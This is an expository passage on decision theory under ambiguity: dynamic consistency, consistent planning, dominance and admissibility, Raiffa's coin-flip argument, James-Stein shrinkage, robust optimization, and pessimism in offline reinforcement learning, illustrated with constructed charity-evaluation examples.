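Hanany and Klibanoff (2007), in *Updating preferences with multiple priors*, keep dynamic consistency and give up consequentialism. After a clue, their agent updates only some of its priors, chosen so that its original plan remains optimal. In Al-Najjar and Weinstein's urn, the agent drops every prior that gives red a probability below one sixth. Under the remaining priors, red and black each have a probability between one third and two thirds after the clue. Both bets are now worth $3.33, so the agent is willing to stick to red. If yellow had paid nothing, the original plan would have been to bet on black, and the agent could have kept all its priors.

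The agent's beliefs after a clue can even depend on options it would never choose. In Hanany and Klibanoff's main example, the probability of red is between 1/4 and 5/12, and a winning bet pays 1. Whether the agent planned to bet on black or on red, it can carry out its plan after the clue by believing that the two colours are equally likely. Hanany and Klibanoff then add an option that pays 19/36 on either colour. The agent rejects this option beforehand, but to reject it again after the clue, it must give its chosen colour a probability of at least 19/36. An agent that planned to bet on black and one that planned to bet on red therefore can no longer share any belief after the same clue.

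Al-Najjar and Weinstein illustrate the problem with a sunk-cost example. Suppose the agent can pay a fee at the start to raise the payoff for yellow from nothing to $10. The agent will pay a $3 fee, because paying and planning to bet on red is worth $3.67, against $3.33 for not paying and betting on black. It will decline a $4 fee. If it then learns that the ball is not yellow, it bets on red if it paid and on black if it declined. The remaining choice is the same in both cases except for money already spent, so Al-Najjar and Weinstein see the textbook mistake of letting a sunk cost affect a decision.

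Siniscalchi replies that the fee only determines which plan is best at the start. The later choices would differ in the same way if there were no fee and someone put the agent in one situation or the other. Those choices depend on how much yellow would have paid, which an agent that has given up consequentialism is supposed to take into account. He is right about the mechanism, but his explanation doesn't make the behaviour more attractive for an agent that is trying to correct its estimates, since the payoff for yellow contains no information about whether a ball is black or red.

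Siniscalchi shares some of these misgivings and gives what he considers a better example. An urn contains 90 balls, of which 30 are black, at most 30 are red, and the rest are yellow. If yellow pays 1, a plan to bet on red is among the best, and to carry it out the agent must discard every prior except the one that gives all three colours equal chances. If yellow pays nothing, the agent keeps all its priors. Whether the agent faces ambiguity after the same clue therefore depends on what yellow pays. Economists since Ellsberg have usually taken ambiguity to depend on information, so Siniscalchi considers this a serious drawback of requiring dynamic consistency.

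*Updating Ambiguity Averse Preferences* (Hanany and Klibanoff, 2009) extends the approach to other models of ambiguity aversion. In *Dynamically Consistent Updating of Multiple Prior Beliefs* (2011), Hanany, Klibanoff and Marom present algorithms that they describe as easy to implement. Al-Najjar and Weinstein object that the rule still gives the agent no guidance beyond making the best plan and sticking to it. A Bayesian can wait for the clue and then work out only what to do next, which may take exponentially less computation when there are many possible clues.

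Epstein and Schneider examine a similar case, a form of Hansen and Sargent's robust control approach, which is the source of multiplier preferences. The agent considers every distribution whose relative entropy from its reference distribution is within a set limit. After new information, it resets that limit to the distance between the reference and the worst case for its chosen plan. The agent therefore sticks to that plan, but it can still reverse its ranking of other plans.

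### Consistent planning

Siniscalchi prefers to keep consequentialism and give up dynamic consistency. In consistent planning, an idea Strotz introduced in the 1950s, the agent predicts what it will choose at each later step and picks the best plan among those it will actually carry out. *Dynamic choice under ambiguity* (Siniscalchi, 2011) shows which preferences over whole decision trees produce this behaviour. Consistent planning works with any attitude to ambiguity and never leads to the certain losses of the naive agent, but it can lead the agent to refuse free information.

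Al-Najjar and Weinstein think that a statistician who chose not to look at some of the data should be embarrassed. They find the refusal especially odd in an ambiguity-averse agent, because a lack of reliable information is the usual justification for ambiguity aversion. Siniscalchi answers that the agent in the urn example refuses the clue so that it can carry out its current plan, not because it is averse to information. If the agent could commit to any plan in advance, a clue could never hurt, because the agent could commit to ignoring it.

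He changes the example to separate the two effects. Without the clue, the agent can now bet either on black or yellow, worth $3.33, or on red alone, worth nothing. With the clue, it can plan to bet on yellow if the ball is yellow and on red if it isn't, and this plan is worth $6.67 before the clue arrives. So the clue is worth $3.33 to an agent that can commit to the plan. An agent that can't commit switches to black as before and gains nothing from the clue.

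Al-Najjar and Weinstein accept that a smoker may sensibly throw away a packet of cigarettes, but they regard a craving as a physical fact and a model of uncertainty as something the agent can revise. Siniscalchi sees no principled way to separate legitimate from illegitimate urges. He assumes the agent has already reflected on its preferences and decided to keep them. If so, he says, critics who call the agent irrational are only expressing their own preference for dynamic consistency.

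That reply is more convincing if ambiguity aversion is a preference than if it is a correction for estimation errors. Someone who adopts it as a correction has chosen a method and can compare it with others. If the method requires them to avoid evidence or restrict their own future choices, that is a drawback.

### The recursive smooth model

Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji published a smooth model for several periods in 2009. As Savochkin and colleagues describe it, the agent first evaluates each option after each possible clue and replaces it with a sure amount that it finds equally good. It then applies φ again to the uncertainty about which clue will arrive:

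score = E[φ(αc₁ + (1 − α)c₂)],

where c₁ and c₂ are the sure amounts after the two clues, α is the probability of the first clue, and the average is over the values of α that the agent considers possible. The agent satisfies both consequentialism and dynamic consistency because it builds the earlier score out of the later ones.

In the $100 example, the sure amount after "not yellow" is about $39 for the plan that originally had known odds and about $52 for the other. Both plans pay $100 if the ball is yellow, so the recursive agent ranks the second plan higher from the beginning. It therefore gives up Ellsberg's choice, as the agent with a rectangular set does.

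Savochkin and colleagues ask when an agent can be consistent in this way and still evaluate whole plans by the original smooth formula. Their theorem, published in the *Journal of Economic Theory* in 2025, applies when each clue leaves at least two outcomes possible. Apart from technical conditions, it allows only three cases: there is no ambiguity about which clue will arrive, there is none left after it arrives, or φ is exponential and the agent's beliefs satisfy a further condition similar to rectangularity.

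Mukerji (2009), another reply to Al-Najjar and Weinstein, argues in *Foundations of Ambiguity and Economic Modelling* that many of their criticisms do not apply to newer models, and that Ellsberg's examples are not the best guide to the practical appeal of ambiguity aversion. The recursive model does avoid the reversals, though in the urn example it does so by changing the agent's initial choice. If the appeal lies in coping with unreliable estimates, failing to reproduce one of Ellsberg's choices may not matter much. Ignoring known facts, as the agent with a rectangular set does, would matter more.

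Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2009), in *Rejoinder*, credit the founders of the ambiguity literature with exposing important weaknesses in economics and game theory. They concede that the Bayesian method doesn't explain what makes beliefs reasonable or how agents should form them. Christian Smith made much the same complaint about priors in charity evaluation. So the critics argue that ambiguity aversion is a bad answer, but they don't claim that Bayesians already have a complete one.

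### A worked example: rules fixed before the data

Choosing after seeing estimates is itself a two-stage problem. An agent can pick a rule before seeing the estimates, such as "take the option with the highest estimate", or wait for the estimates and then apply maxmin. The following constructed example shows that these two approaches can lead to different choices.

Programmes A and B rest on rival theories, exactly one of which is right. The programme with the right theory saves 100 lives and the other saves none. A third programme saves 60 lives for certain. A study will rank either A or B first, and it has a 70% chance of ranking the right one first, whichever that is. The evaluator knows only that the prior probability that A's theory is right is between 0.3 and 0.7.

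Before the study is run, the best rule is to follow its result. The evaluator then picks the right programme 70% of the time and saves 70 lives on average, whatever the prior. No rule can guarantee a higher average, because 70 is the highest average possible if the two theories are equally likely.

Now suppose the study ranks A first. If the prior probability of A's theory was 0.3, the posterior is

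(0.3 × 0.7) / (0.3 × 0.7 + 0.7 × 0.3) = 0.5,

and if the prior was 0.7, the posterior is about 0.84. A's worst case is therefore 50 lives, and a maxmin evaluator who updates each prior chooses the certain 60 instead. By symmetry, the same happens if the study ranks B first. So the evaluator always saves 60 lives, although following the study would have saved 70 on average under every prior in the set. (Following the study isn't better in every state, since a misleading result leaves the evaluator with nothing.)

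The difference arises because the worst prior for A depends on the result. It is 0.3 after a result in favour of A and 0.7 after a result in favour of B. An evaluator who scores a rule beforehand has to use one prior for both results. A low prior for A makes a result in favour of A less trustworthy and a result in favour of B more trustworthy, and these effects cancel out for the rule as a whole. An evaluator who waits for the result loses this hedge, as does the agent in the urn example.

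Each repair has the same price here as in the urn:

- The smallest rectangular set includes a prior under which A's theory has a 50% chance after a result for A, and B's theory has a 50% chance after a result for B. Under that prior the study is no better than a coin toss. The evaluator scores the rule at 50 and consistently ignores a study that they know to be right 70% of the time.
- With plan-dependent updating, the evaluator follows the study. To do so, they must discard every prior below about 0.39 if the result favours A, and every prior above about 0.61 if it favours B.
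- With consistent planning, the evaluator foresees choosing the certain 60 whatever the result, and so would pay nothing for the study. An evaluator who could commit to following it would gain 10 lives on average.

In this example, an evaluator using the smooth model abandons the rule less readily. Suppose the prior is equally likely to be 0.3 or 0.7, φ is exponential with parameter λ, and the evaluator uses Bayesian updating for both the distributions and their weights. They then abandon the rule only if λ is above about 0.08, four times the 0.02 used in the earlier charity examples. At λ = 0.02, A scores about 67 after a result in its favour, and the evaluator chooses it.

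The two versions of maxmin sometimes agree. If the only options are the certain 60 and a single programme that either saves 100 lives or saves none, a low prior for that programme is the worst case after every result, so the evaluator makes the same choices whether they fix a rule beforehand or wait. The two versions can conflict only if a prior that is bad for one option is good for another. A long list of candidates, some based on rival theories, may well include such options.

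This result is awkward for a correction to the optimizer's curse, because the size of the correction depends on when the evaluator applies maxmin. With the same priors and the same attitude to ambiguity, an evaluator completely trusts the option that looks best in the study if they fix their rule beforehand, but never trusts it if they choose afterwards.

### Why the Bayesian correction avoids this

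With a single prior, the average value of a rule is a weighted sum over the possible results:

value of rule = Σ P(result) × E[value of the chosen option given the result].

Under a single prior, a plan's expected value is a sum with one term for each possible result, and the choice made after a result affects only that result's term. The evaluator therefore maximises the sum by choosing the option with the highest posterior mean after each result. This is also the best choice once the result is known, so the evaluator has no reason to abandon the plan. Maxmin does not guarantee this, because the prior that minimises the whole sum need not minimise the average conditional on each result.

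Shrinkage is a calculation of this kind. An evaluator will choose the same programme whether they write down the shrinkage weights before any estimates arrive or work out posterior means afterwards. The same is true of a hierarchical model. Hanany and Klibanoff therefore say that dynamic consistency comes "for free" under expected utility. A Bayesian who is free to ignore evidence also never has a reason to refuse it.

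A Bayesian sticks to a plan even if the prior is wrong. In the example, a Bayesian who gives A's theory a prior probability of 0.5 follows the study and saves 70 lives on average. One who is sure that the probability is 0.3 takes the certain 60 if the result favours A and chooses B otherwise. This saves about 74 lives on average if the true figure is 0.3, but only about 56 if it is 0.7, which is fewer than the 60 saved by the maxmin evaluator who abandons the rule.

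## Do the models ever choose a dominated option?

A dominated option is a poor choice whatever the probabilities are, because some available alternative is never worse and sometimes better. Most other objections to a choice depend on what the agent should have believed. Siniscalchi defends agents that change their plans or turn down free information, but still refuses to call preferences rational if they lead to strictly dominated choices. A remedy for overestimated options should at least avoid dominated ones, but "dominated" has several meanings, and the models avoid some kinds of dominated option better than others.

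### Three meanings of dominance

One option statewise dominates another if it is at least as good in every possible state of the world and better in at least one. Checking this requires no probabilities.

One option stochastically dominates another if it is at least as likely to pay any given amount or more, and more likely for some amounts. Suppose X pays 3 if a fair coin lands heads and 1 if it lands tails, while Y pays 1 on heads and 2 on tails. X is better on heads and Y is better on tails, so neither dominates state by state. But X is as likely to pay 3 as Y is to pay 2, and both otherwise pay 1, so X stochastically dominates Y. If an agent considers several distributions, a fair test is whether one option dominates under all of them. If the test used only the agent's average belief, any ambiguity-averse agent would fail it, since it may prefer a known one-third chance of winning to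 an ambiguous bet that it expects to win 35% of the time.

A rule is a way of turning data into choices. One rule dominates another if its average result, over the data that might arrive, is at least as good under every hypothesis about the world and better under some. A rule is admissible if no other rule dominates it. In the earlier example of two programmes with rival theories, the maxmin evaluator who waits for the study always chooses to save 60 lives for certain, although following the study saves 70 on average whichever theory is right. Always choosing the 60 is therefore inadmissible, even though it is not dominated state by state.

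### An option that is better under both hypotheses

Suppose two hypotheses are equally likely. Option A is worth 0.5 under both. Option B is worth 1 under one and 101 under the other, so it is better than A whichever is true. B has a mean of 51 and a standard deviation of 50. An agent that ranks options by mean minus 1.1 standard deviations gives B a score of 51 − 55 = −4, so it picks A.

Maxmin picks B, whose worst case is 1 against A's 0.5. The smooth model also picks B, because φ rises with expected utility and B has the higher expected utility under each hypothesis. Al-Najjar and Weinstein note that every axiomatic model of ambiguity aversion they know of assumes, as these two do, that agents respect statewise dominance.

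Maxmin can still be indifferent between A and B. If A is worth 1 under both hypotheses, both options have a worst case of 1, although B is never worse than A and may be worth 100 more. The smooth model and multiplier preferences rank B higher, as long as both hypotheses have nonzero probability. A maxmin agent needs a way to break such ties, for example by comparing average values.

The penalty rule fails because a standard deviation counts good surprises as well as bad ones. Take a sure amount and add a bonus of D that arrives with probability p. The mean rises by pD and the standard deviation by D√(p(1 − p)), so the score falls whenever

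k > √(p/(1 − p)).

With k = 2, any bonus with less than an 80% chance of arriving makes an option look worse. If the chance is 1%, a k of just over 0.1 is enough to make the option look worse.

The earlier charity examples did not have this problem because their errors were normal. When two bell curves have different spreads, the wider one has better best cases and worse worst cases, so neither option dominates. When the spreads are equal, the rule picks the higher estimate. The rule can choose a dominated option when prospects are lopsided, as with research that will probably achieve little but could achieve an enormous amount. Ranking such prospects by a low percentile is safer. The fifth percentile of a normal estimate is V − 1.645σ, but B's is 1, so an agent that ranks options by fifth percentiles picks B.

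### The monotone repair of mean-variance preferences

Models of investment often score a portfolio by its mean minus λ/2 times its variance, which is also the smooth model's score for a normally distributed estimate. *Portfolio Selection with Monotone Mean-Variance Preferences* (Maccheroni, Marinacci and colleagues, 2004) gives a simple case in which this formula scores a dominated prospect higher. One prospect pays 1, 2, 3 or 4 in four equally likely states, and the other pays the same except for 5 instead of 4 in the last state. With λ = 2, the first scores 1.25 and the second 0.56.

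A small increase in the payoff f(s) of a state with probability P(s) changes the score at a rate of

P(s) × [1 − λ(f(s) − mean)].

This is negative once the payoff exceeds the mean by more than 1/λ. Maccheroni and colleagues keep the formula for prospects that have no such payoffs. For the rest, they cap the payoffs at the highest level that exceeds the mean of the capped prospect by no more than 1/λ, and then apply the formula. They show that this is the most cautious extension of the formula that never ranks a prospect above one that pays at least as much in every state. The extended formula is also a worst case over distributions with a penalty for distance from a reference distribution, as in multiplier preferences, but with a different measure of distance.

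With λ = 0.044, the plain formula again gives B a score of −4. The repair caps the payoff of 101 at about 46.5 and gives B about 12.4, so the agent picks B. The exact smooth score with an exponential φ and the same λ is about 16.5. The score of −4 comes from applying a formula for bell curves to an option whose payoffs don't follow one. But the repaired agent ignores any amount above the cap, so it is indifferent between B and a version of B that pays 60 instead of 101.

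The repair matters more when an investor chooses how much to buy. In one of Maccheroni and colleagues' examples, a risky asset returns between −3% and 5%, and the optimal holding under both versions of the formula is 2.08 times the investor's wealth, which requires borrowing. If the highest possible return rises to 200% and nothing else changes, the optimal holding falls to 0.06 times wealth under the plain formula but only to 1.84 under the repaired one.

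The repair can also weaken the protection against overestimated options. With λ = 0.02, the plain formula correctly ranks the grounded programme, with an estimate of 150 and a score of 125, above the speculative one, with an estimate of 400 and a score of 0. By an added calculation, the repaired scores are about 127 and 194, so the repaired agent picks the wrong programme. Much of the plain formula's penalty on the speculative programme came from counting its good possibilities against it. The repaired agent picks the grounded programme only if λ is above about 0.057, more than four times the plain formula's threshold.

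### Wald's theorem

Abraham Wald published his complete class theorem in 1947. In its simplest form, with finitely many hypotheses and options, the theorem is that if no prior makes a rule the best on average, that rule is dominated by another rule or by a random choice among other rules.

The example of the rival theories shows why. We can draw each rule as a point whose first coordinate is the average number of lives it saves if A's theory is right, and whose second is the average if B's is right. Always choosing A gives (100, 0), and following the study gives (70, 70). Choosing A after a result in its favour and otherwise taking the certain 60 gives (88, 42). Always taking the 60 gives (60, 60). Choosing between two rules at random can give any point on the line between them, depending on the probabilities used, so the available points fill a convex shape.

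An undominated rule lies on the upper right edge of this shape, where a straight line can touch the shape without cutting through it. The line's slope gives the relative weights of the two hypotheses, and these weights form a prior under which the rule is best. Following the study is best when the prior probability of A's theory is between about 0.39 and 0.61. The point (60, 60) lies inside the shape, so no prior makes it best.

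An agent that uses an ambiguity model to choose a rule before seeing the data treats each rule as an option, whose value under a hypothesis is its average over the data. If the model respects statewise dominance, it then also respects dominance between rules. An agent that applies the model only after seeing the data may follow a dominated rule, as the evaluator who always takes the 60 does. Maximising the posterior mean gives an admissible rule whether the agent chooses before or after seeing the data, provided that its prior gives every hypothesis some weight.

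In the table, a model passes if it never strictly prefers the dominated option or rule.

| Model | Statewise | Stochastic, under every distribution considered | Between rules for using data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean minus k standard deviations | Fails | Fails | Can fail, but passes with normal errors of known size |
| Monotone mean-variance | Passes, with ties | Passes, with ties | Passes if fixed in advance, with ties |
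| Maxmin | Passes, with ties | Passes, with ties | Passes if fixed in advance, with ties |
| Smooth and multiplier | Pass | Pass | Pass if fixed in advance |
| Posterior mean | Passes | Passes | Passes |

### Raiffa's coin and Kuzmics's argument

Howard Raiffa answered Ellsberg in 1961 with an argument about flipping a coin. *Randomization advice and ambiguity aversion* (Kuzmics, Rogers and Zhang, 2023) uses a version with two urns. One holds 49 white balls and 51 red ones. The other holds 100 balls that are green or yellow in an unknown proportion. You may bet on white from the first urn, or on green or yellow from the second. Many people choose white, which has a 49% chance of winning. Raiffa's alternative is to flip a fair coin and bet on green if it lands heads and on yellow if it lands tails. Whichever colour is drawn, the coin has a 50% chance of having picked it. The coin flip therefore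 dominates the bet on white, although betting on green alone or yellow alone does not.

Kuzmics (2017), in *Abraham Wald's complete class theorem and Knightian uncertainty*, concludes that an ambiguity-averse agent that can randomize chooses as if it maximised expected utility, even if it follows maxmin. Greinecker and Kuzmics (2022) explain the argument in *Limit Orders and Knightian Uncertainty*. An agent following a standard ambiguity model never chooses an option that a single alternative dominates. If random choices count as alternatives, the agent also never chooses an option that a random choice dominates. By Wald's theorem, every option that remains maximises expected utility for some prior.

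But the prior may change from one problem to the next. In Ellsberg's three-colour urn, preferring red to black makes sense if there are few black balls, and preferring "black or yellow" to "red or yellow" makes sense if there are few yellow ones. Each choice is the best for some prior, so no coin flip between the two bets on offer dominates it. Saito (2014), in *Preferences for Flexibility and Randomization under Uncertainty*, makes the related objection that Raiffa's hedge works only if the agent is free to bet on either colour, a point Ellsberg had already raised.

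### Does it matter when the coin lands?

Saito also objects that there are two ways to value the coin flip. If you consider each colour of ball in turn, you have a 50% chance of winning. If you consider each side of the coin in turn, you have an ambiguous bet on either green or yellow. A maxmin agent who thinks any mixture possible values both bets at zero, so the second calculation makes the coin flip worth zero. Saito's model gives a weight of δ to the first calculation and 1 − δ to the second. The flip is then worth δ/2 of the prize, which exceeds the value of a 49% chance of winning on white only if δ is above 0.98.

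Akita and Nakamura (2025), in *Randomization and ambiguity perception*, go further, with an agent that dislikes flipping a coin before the state is settled. Suppose you can bet on the temperature in Athens or in Beijing, and you know little about either city. If a coin picks the city, your bet is still ambiguous, and two unfamiliar climates matter instead of one. Their agent can narrow its set of priors, but this takes mental effort, so it prefers to think about only one city. In Ke and Zhang's (2020) *Randomization and Ambiguity Aversion*, the effect of randomizing depends on how much is already settled before the agent moves.

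The timing matters if someone can see the coin and then change the urn. Otherwise, if a proportion p of the balls are green, the coin flip wins with probability ½p + ½(1 − p) = ½ in either order. A charity programme's true value doesn't depend on an evaluator's coin, so in that case the objection is about how the agent calculates, and Raiffa's calculation uses more of what the agent knows.

In experiments, it seems to make little difference whether the randomization comes before or after the draw. Oechssler, Rau and Roomets (2019), in *Hedging, ambiguity, and the reversal of order axiom*, varied this order and found that subjects seemed indifferent to it, though few took an obvious chance to hedge. In *Randomize at your own Risk*, about 50% of subjects showed strict ambiguity aversion when they made a single choice. The share fell to 25–29% when they made several choices and a die determined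 which one counted, whether the die was rolled before or after the draw.

### Which conclusions need commitment

After the coin lands heads, the agent holds a bet on green but has learned nothing about the urn, so if it preferred white to green before, it still does. *Dynamic Semi-Consistency* (Bade 2016) shows that the agent can keep the bet assigned by the coin flip only by changing its preferences in response to an irrelevant event. An agent that always carries out its best initial plan, even when that plan is random, is indistinguishable from a Bayesian, but one that carries out only its non-random plans can behave differently.

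Kuzmics and colleagues removed this difficulty for some subjects by offering the coin flip as a fourth bet, which a third party carried out after the draws. With this bet available, 37% still chose white, compared with 23% of subjects who had also watched two short videos analysing the coin flip. Without it, 45% chose white, compared with 58% of subjects who had watched similar videos. The rise from 45% to 58% could be chance, but the gap between 23% and 58% is too large for that. This gap suggests that many people want the hedge but can't create it or commit to it themselves.

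The statewise and stochastic results in the table require no commitment. Kuzmics's conclusion requires the agent to commit to following the coin flip and to believe that the coin removes the ambiguity. The admissibility of rules based on ambiguity models also requires commitment, because the agent must still follow its rule after seeing the data.

Beating the cautious choice doesn't always require a coin, because noisy data can supply the randomness. In *An Ellsberg paradox for ambiguity aversion* (2022), the agent sees two sample draws from the green and yellow urn before betting. A cautious agent might bet on white whenever the sample contains one ball of each colour. Betting on the colour drawn first is better. The two orders are equally likely, so this rule wins half the time in such cases, against 49% for white. It involves no deliberate randomization, but an agent that updates each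 prior may still prefer white once it has seen the sample.

Market prices can serve the same purpose. In an example from Greinecker and Kuzmics, an asset will be worth either −1 or 1. Its price is equally likely to be anywhere between −1 and 1 and contains no information about which value is correct. A maxmin trader who sees the price first and thinks either value possible never trades. But an order placed in advance to buy one unit at any negative price and sell one at any positive price earns 0.5 on average, whatever the asset is worth. Greinecker and Kuzmics prove that when traders can place such orders, expected utility with the same attitude to risk can explain every choice that ambiguity aversion can.

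### Stein's result and the highest raw estimate

In 1956, the statistician Charles Stein proved that raw estimates of three or more quantities are inadmissible if the goal is to minimise total squared error. With equal normal noise, another method has a lower average error whatever the true values are. The version that Stein later published with Willard James multiplies every estimate by

1 − (n − 2)σ²/ΣVᵢ²,

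where n is the number of estimates. For thirty grounded programmes, ΣVᵢ² is typically about 375,000 and σ² is 2,500, so the factor is about 0.81. This is close to the correct shrinkage weight of 0.8, and the formula gets there without a prior.

James and Stein's formula multiplies every estimate by the same factor, so the highest stays highest. (If the factor would be negative, statisticians usually set it to zero, which leaves a tie.) The formula reduces total squared error, but the agent picks the same option and so has the same regret. The inadmissibility of the raw estimates therefore doesn't imply that picking the highest one is inadmissible.

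With normal errors of known size, no rule dominates picking the highest raw estimate, even if some estimates are noisier than others. Under a prior where each option's true value has a mean of zero and a standard deviation twice that of the noise in its estimate, each option's posterior mean is 0.8 times its estimate. The option with the highest raw estimate then also has the highest posterior mean, so picking it is the best rule for that prior. Any rule that sometimes picks differently does worse on average under that prior, so it can't dominate, because a dominating rule must do at least as well under every prior.

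Admissibility is therefore a weak reason to use a rule. Picking the highest raw estimate was a bad rule in titotal's mixed field of grounded and speculative programmes. Its choices suit a field where speculative programmes vary four times as much as grounded ones, but in titotal's field the two kinds varied equally.

The lower confidence bound rule, V − kσ, passes the dominance test for a similar reason. It is the best rule if each option's true value has a prior mean of −kσ and a prior standard deviation of σ, because the posterior mean is then half of V − kσ. With k = 2, an evaluator who uses the rule chooses as if grounded programmes lose 100 lives on average and speculative ones lose 400. The same argument works if k is negative, which gives noisy estimates a bonus. So when errors are normal, dominance can't determine how large the ambiguity penalty should be, or whether it should be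 a penalty rather than a bonus.

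## What can be guaranteed without a trusted prior

Dominance puts almost no limit on the size of an ambiguity penalty. An evaluator who trusts no prior may still want a rule that guarantees something whatever the true values are. The argument for worst-case rules is strongest here, because a bound on the worst case is such a guarantee. But some theorems guarantee the accuracy of the forecast for the chosen option and others guarantee the quality of the choice, and a rule can be the best possible for one and poor for the other.

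### Worst cases built around the data

Suppose a retailer has sales records for T days and can work out what each of several stocking plans would have earned on each day. Empirical optimization picks the plan with the highest average over those days. Distributionally robust optimization, which is more cautious, ranks each plan by its lowest expected value across all probability distributions close enough to the observed frequencies. This is maxmin expected utility with a set of distributions that comes from the data.

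The retailer still has to decide how large the set should be and how to measure closeness. Van Parys, Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn (2017), in *From Data to Decisions*, derived both from a requirement on the forecast. They count a disappointment whenever the true expected value of the chosen plan is worse than its forecast. A plain average is too optimistic about half the time even when there is only one plan and so no selection, however many days of data there are. They therefore required the probability of disappointment to fall roughly at least as fast as e^(−rT) as the number of days T grows, whatever the true distribution is. They then looked for the forecast that meets this requirement with the smallest deduction.

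They placed almost no restrictions on how a forecast could depend on the data, but the answer was unique. It is the worst case over all distributions within a relative entropy of r from the observed frequencies. The proof has two halves:

- If the true distribution is in the set, the worst case can't be better than the truth, so there is no disappointment. Disappointment requires data that lie further than r from the truth, and a classic theorem by Sanov shows that the probability of such data falls like e^(−rT).
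- If some other forecast is more optimistic for even one possible set of frequencies, then some distribution closer than r to those frequencies would make it disappoint. Data of that kind are too likely under that distribution, so the other forecast breaks the requirement.

Relative entropy depends on the direction in which it is measured, and most earlier work used the direction that excludes any outcome missing from the data. If every trial so far has succeeded, the resulting set contains only a success probability of 100%. The set that Van Parys and colleagues recommend also allows for unseen failures. With r = 0.1, it includes success probabilities down to about 90%.

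The theorem describes what happens as T grows, but for any fixed T, the probability of disappointment is at most (T + 1)^d × e^(−rT), where d is the number of possible outcomes. With five outcomes and r = 0.1, this bound drops below 5% only after about 320 observations. The number of plans doesn't appear in the bound, because data close to the truth prevent disappointment whichever plan is chosen. However, d can grow with the number of plans. If each of thirty programmes either succeeds or fails, there are about a billion combined outcomes.

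For small r, the deduction is about √(2r) standard deviations of a single day's result. The standard error of an average over T days is smaller than that standard deviation by a factor of √T, so the rule is a lower confidence bound with

k = √(2rT).

With r = 0.02, k rises from 2 after 100 days to 20 after 10,000 days. A correction for noise should shrink as evidence accumulates, but this deduction, measured in money, never does, because the guarantee requires the forecast to hold with ever higher probability. If an evaluator instead fixed k and let r fall as k²/(2T), the deduction would shrink, but the probability of disappointment would stay roughly constant.

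### A reliable forecast and a worse choice

Lam (2021), in *On the Impossibility of Statistically Improving Empirical Optimization*, proved that in large samples, empirical optimization cannot be improved by adding caution that shrinks to zero as data accumulate. The result covers robust optimization with a shrinking uncertainty set and penalties on extreme decisions. In large samples, anyone who prefers smaller losses and dislikes variable ones will like empirical optimization at least as much as these methods.

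A decision with one dial shows why. Suppose the decision is how much to order, and that missing the best amount by x costs x². The plain method misses by a random error e, which is as likely to be positive as negative. A cautious method shifts the order by a further amount c, so its loss is

(e + c)² = e² + c² + 2ec.

Here e² is the plain method's loss and c² is the loss added by the shift. The remaining term, 2ec, averages zero because the shift is as likely to worsen the error as to offset it. If e is equally likely to be 1 or −1 and c is 0.5, the plain method's loss is always 1, while the cautious method's loss is either 2.25 or 0.25, averaging 1.25.

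Lam agrees that a carefully tuned penalty can lower the average error in regression, but shows that the gain shrinks like 1/T² while the loss shrinks only like 1/T. The gain is also smaller than the extra variability that the penalty causes. The same limit applies to Bayesian methods. With enough data, choosing by the posterior mean performs just like the plain method, because the weight on the prior fades.

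Van Parys and colleagues call robust optimization optimal, while Lam proves that it can't beat the plain method. Lam explains that both results hold because the first concerns whether the forecast for the chosen plan is a reliable bound, and the second concerns how much the plan is truly worth. In a constructed example, a retailer chooses between plan A, which earns 10 a day on average with a standard deviation of 5, and plan B, which earns 9 with a standard deviation of 1. With r = 0.08, the robust method deducts about 0.4 standard deviations, so A scores 8, B scores 8.6, and the retailer picks B. The forecast of 8.6 is safe because B really earns 9, but the retailer gives up 1 a day, and more data won't change the choice.

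Lam accepts that someone facing high stakes may prefer a reliable bound to the best average. A hospital that must not exceed its budget might reasonably accept a worse average to get one. But this is a reason to value certainty and has little to do with correcting an overestimate.

His theorem also has conditions that a charity evaluator seldom meets. It assumes plenty of data for each decision variable and losses that change smoothly with the decision, which is not true of picking one programme from a list. Lam names several situations in which other methods can do better:

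- With small samples, some inventory rules beat the plain method consistently.
- With many variables of which only a few matter, certain penalties help.
- In some problems that aren't smooth, a robust method makes losses shrink like 1/T where the plain method manages only 1/√T.
- When someone faces many similar problems at once, pulling each solution towards a pooled one can help, in the same spirit as James and Stein's estimator.

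The last of these comes closest to the evaluator's position, and its remedy is shrinkage towards what the options have in common.

### Pessimism when the agent can't collect more data

Machine learning researchers study a similar problem called offline reinforcement learning. An agent must learn how to act from a fixed set of records, such as hospital files or logs of human driving, without trying anything out. Some actions hardly appear in the records. Jin, Yang and Wang (2020), in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, distinguish two ways this causes losses. The records may contain too little about the best course of action, which they call intrinsic uncertainty. Alternatively, a poor course of action that rarely appears may look excellent by chance. They call this spurious correlation, and it is another form of the optimizer's curse.

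Their remedy is to subtract a penalty for uncertainty at every step of the plan. Agents that can experiment often add a bonus for uncertainty, to encourage exploration, and this method simply reverses the sign. For a single choice it is the lower confidence bound rule, and the guarantee takes one line to derive. Let bᵢ be k standard errors for option i, and suppose that every true value lies within bᵢ of its estimate. If c is the chosen option and b* is the margin for the truly best one, then

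μ(c) ≥ V(c) − b(c) ≥ V(best) − b* ≥ μ(best) − 2b*.

The first and last steps use the margins. The middle step holds because the rule picked c over the best option. So the regret is at most 2b*, however many poorly understood options there are and however noisy their estimates. For choosing the option with the highest raw estimate, the same argument gives a limit of b* + b(c), which is large whenever the chosen option is noisy.

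Jin and colleagues extend this to plans with many steps. They show that for one widely studied class of problems, no method can have a much better guarantee, apart from factors that depend on the plan's length and the number of features describing it. They assume only that the records come from the environment in which the agent will act, so the records need not cover every action.

The bound can still be weak. For thirty programmes, k must be about 3.14 for all the margins to hold at once with 95% probability. If the best programme is grounded, with a standard error of 50, the bound on regret is 314 lives per million dollars. The best programme in titotal's simulation typically saves only about 200, so even a random pick would usually fall within the bound. With a standard error of 5, the bound would be 31, which is useful.

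### Optimists have guarantees too

Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *On the Optimality of Batch Policy Optimization Algorithms*, tested the claim that pessimism is optimal. They studied every rule that ranks options by the estimate plus or minus a fixed number of standard errors. A rule is pessimistic if it subtracts standard errors, greedy if it makes no adjustment, and optimistic if it adds them, which gives noisy options a bonus. They compared each rule's worst-case regret with the minimax regret, which is the lowest worst-case regret that any rule could achieve.

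As long as the adjustment isn't too large, all the rules have the lowest possible worst-case regret, apart from a logarithmic factor. This minimax regret depends mainly on the option with the least data, which may be much better or much worse than it looks, and no rule can determine which. Pessimistic rules have high regret if it is much better, and optimistic rules if it is much worse. This is consistent with the result of Jin and colleagues, because other rules can match a rule that can't be improved on in the worst case.

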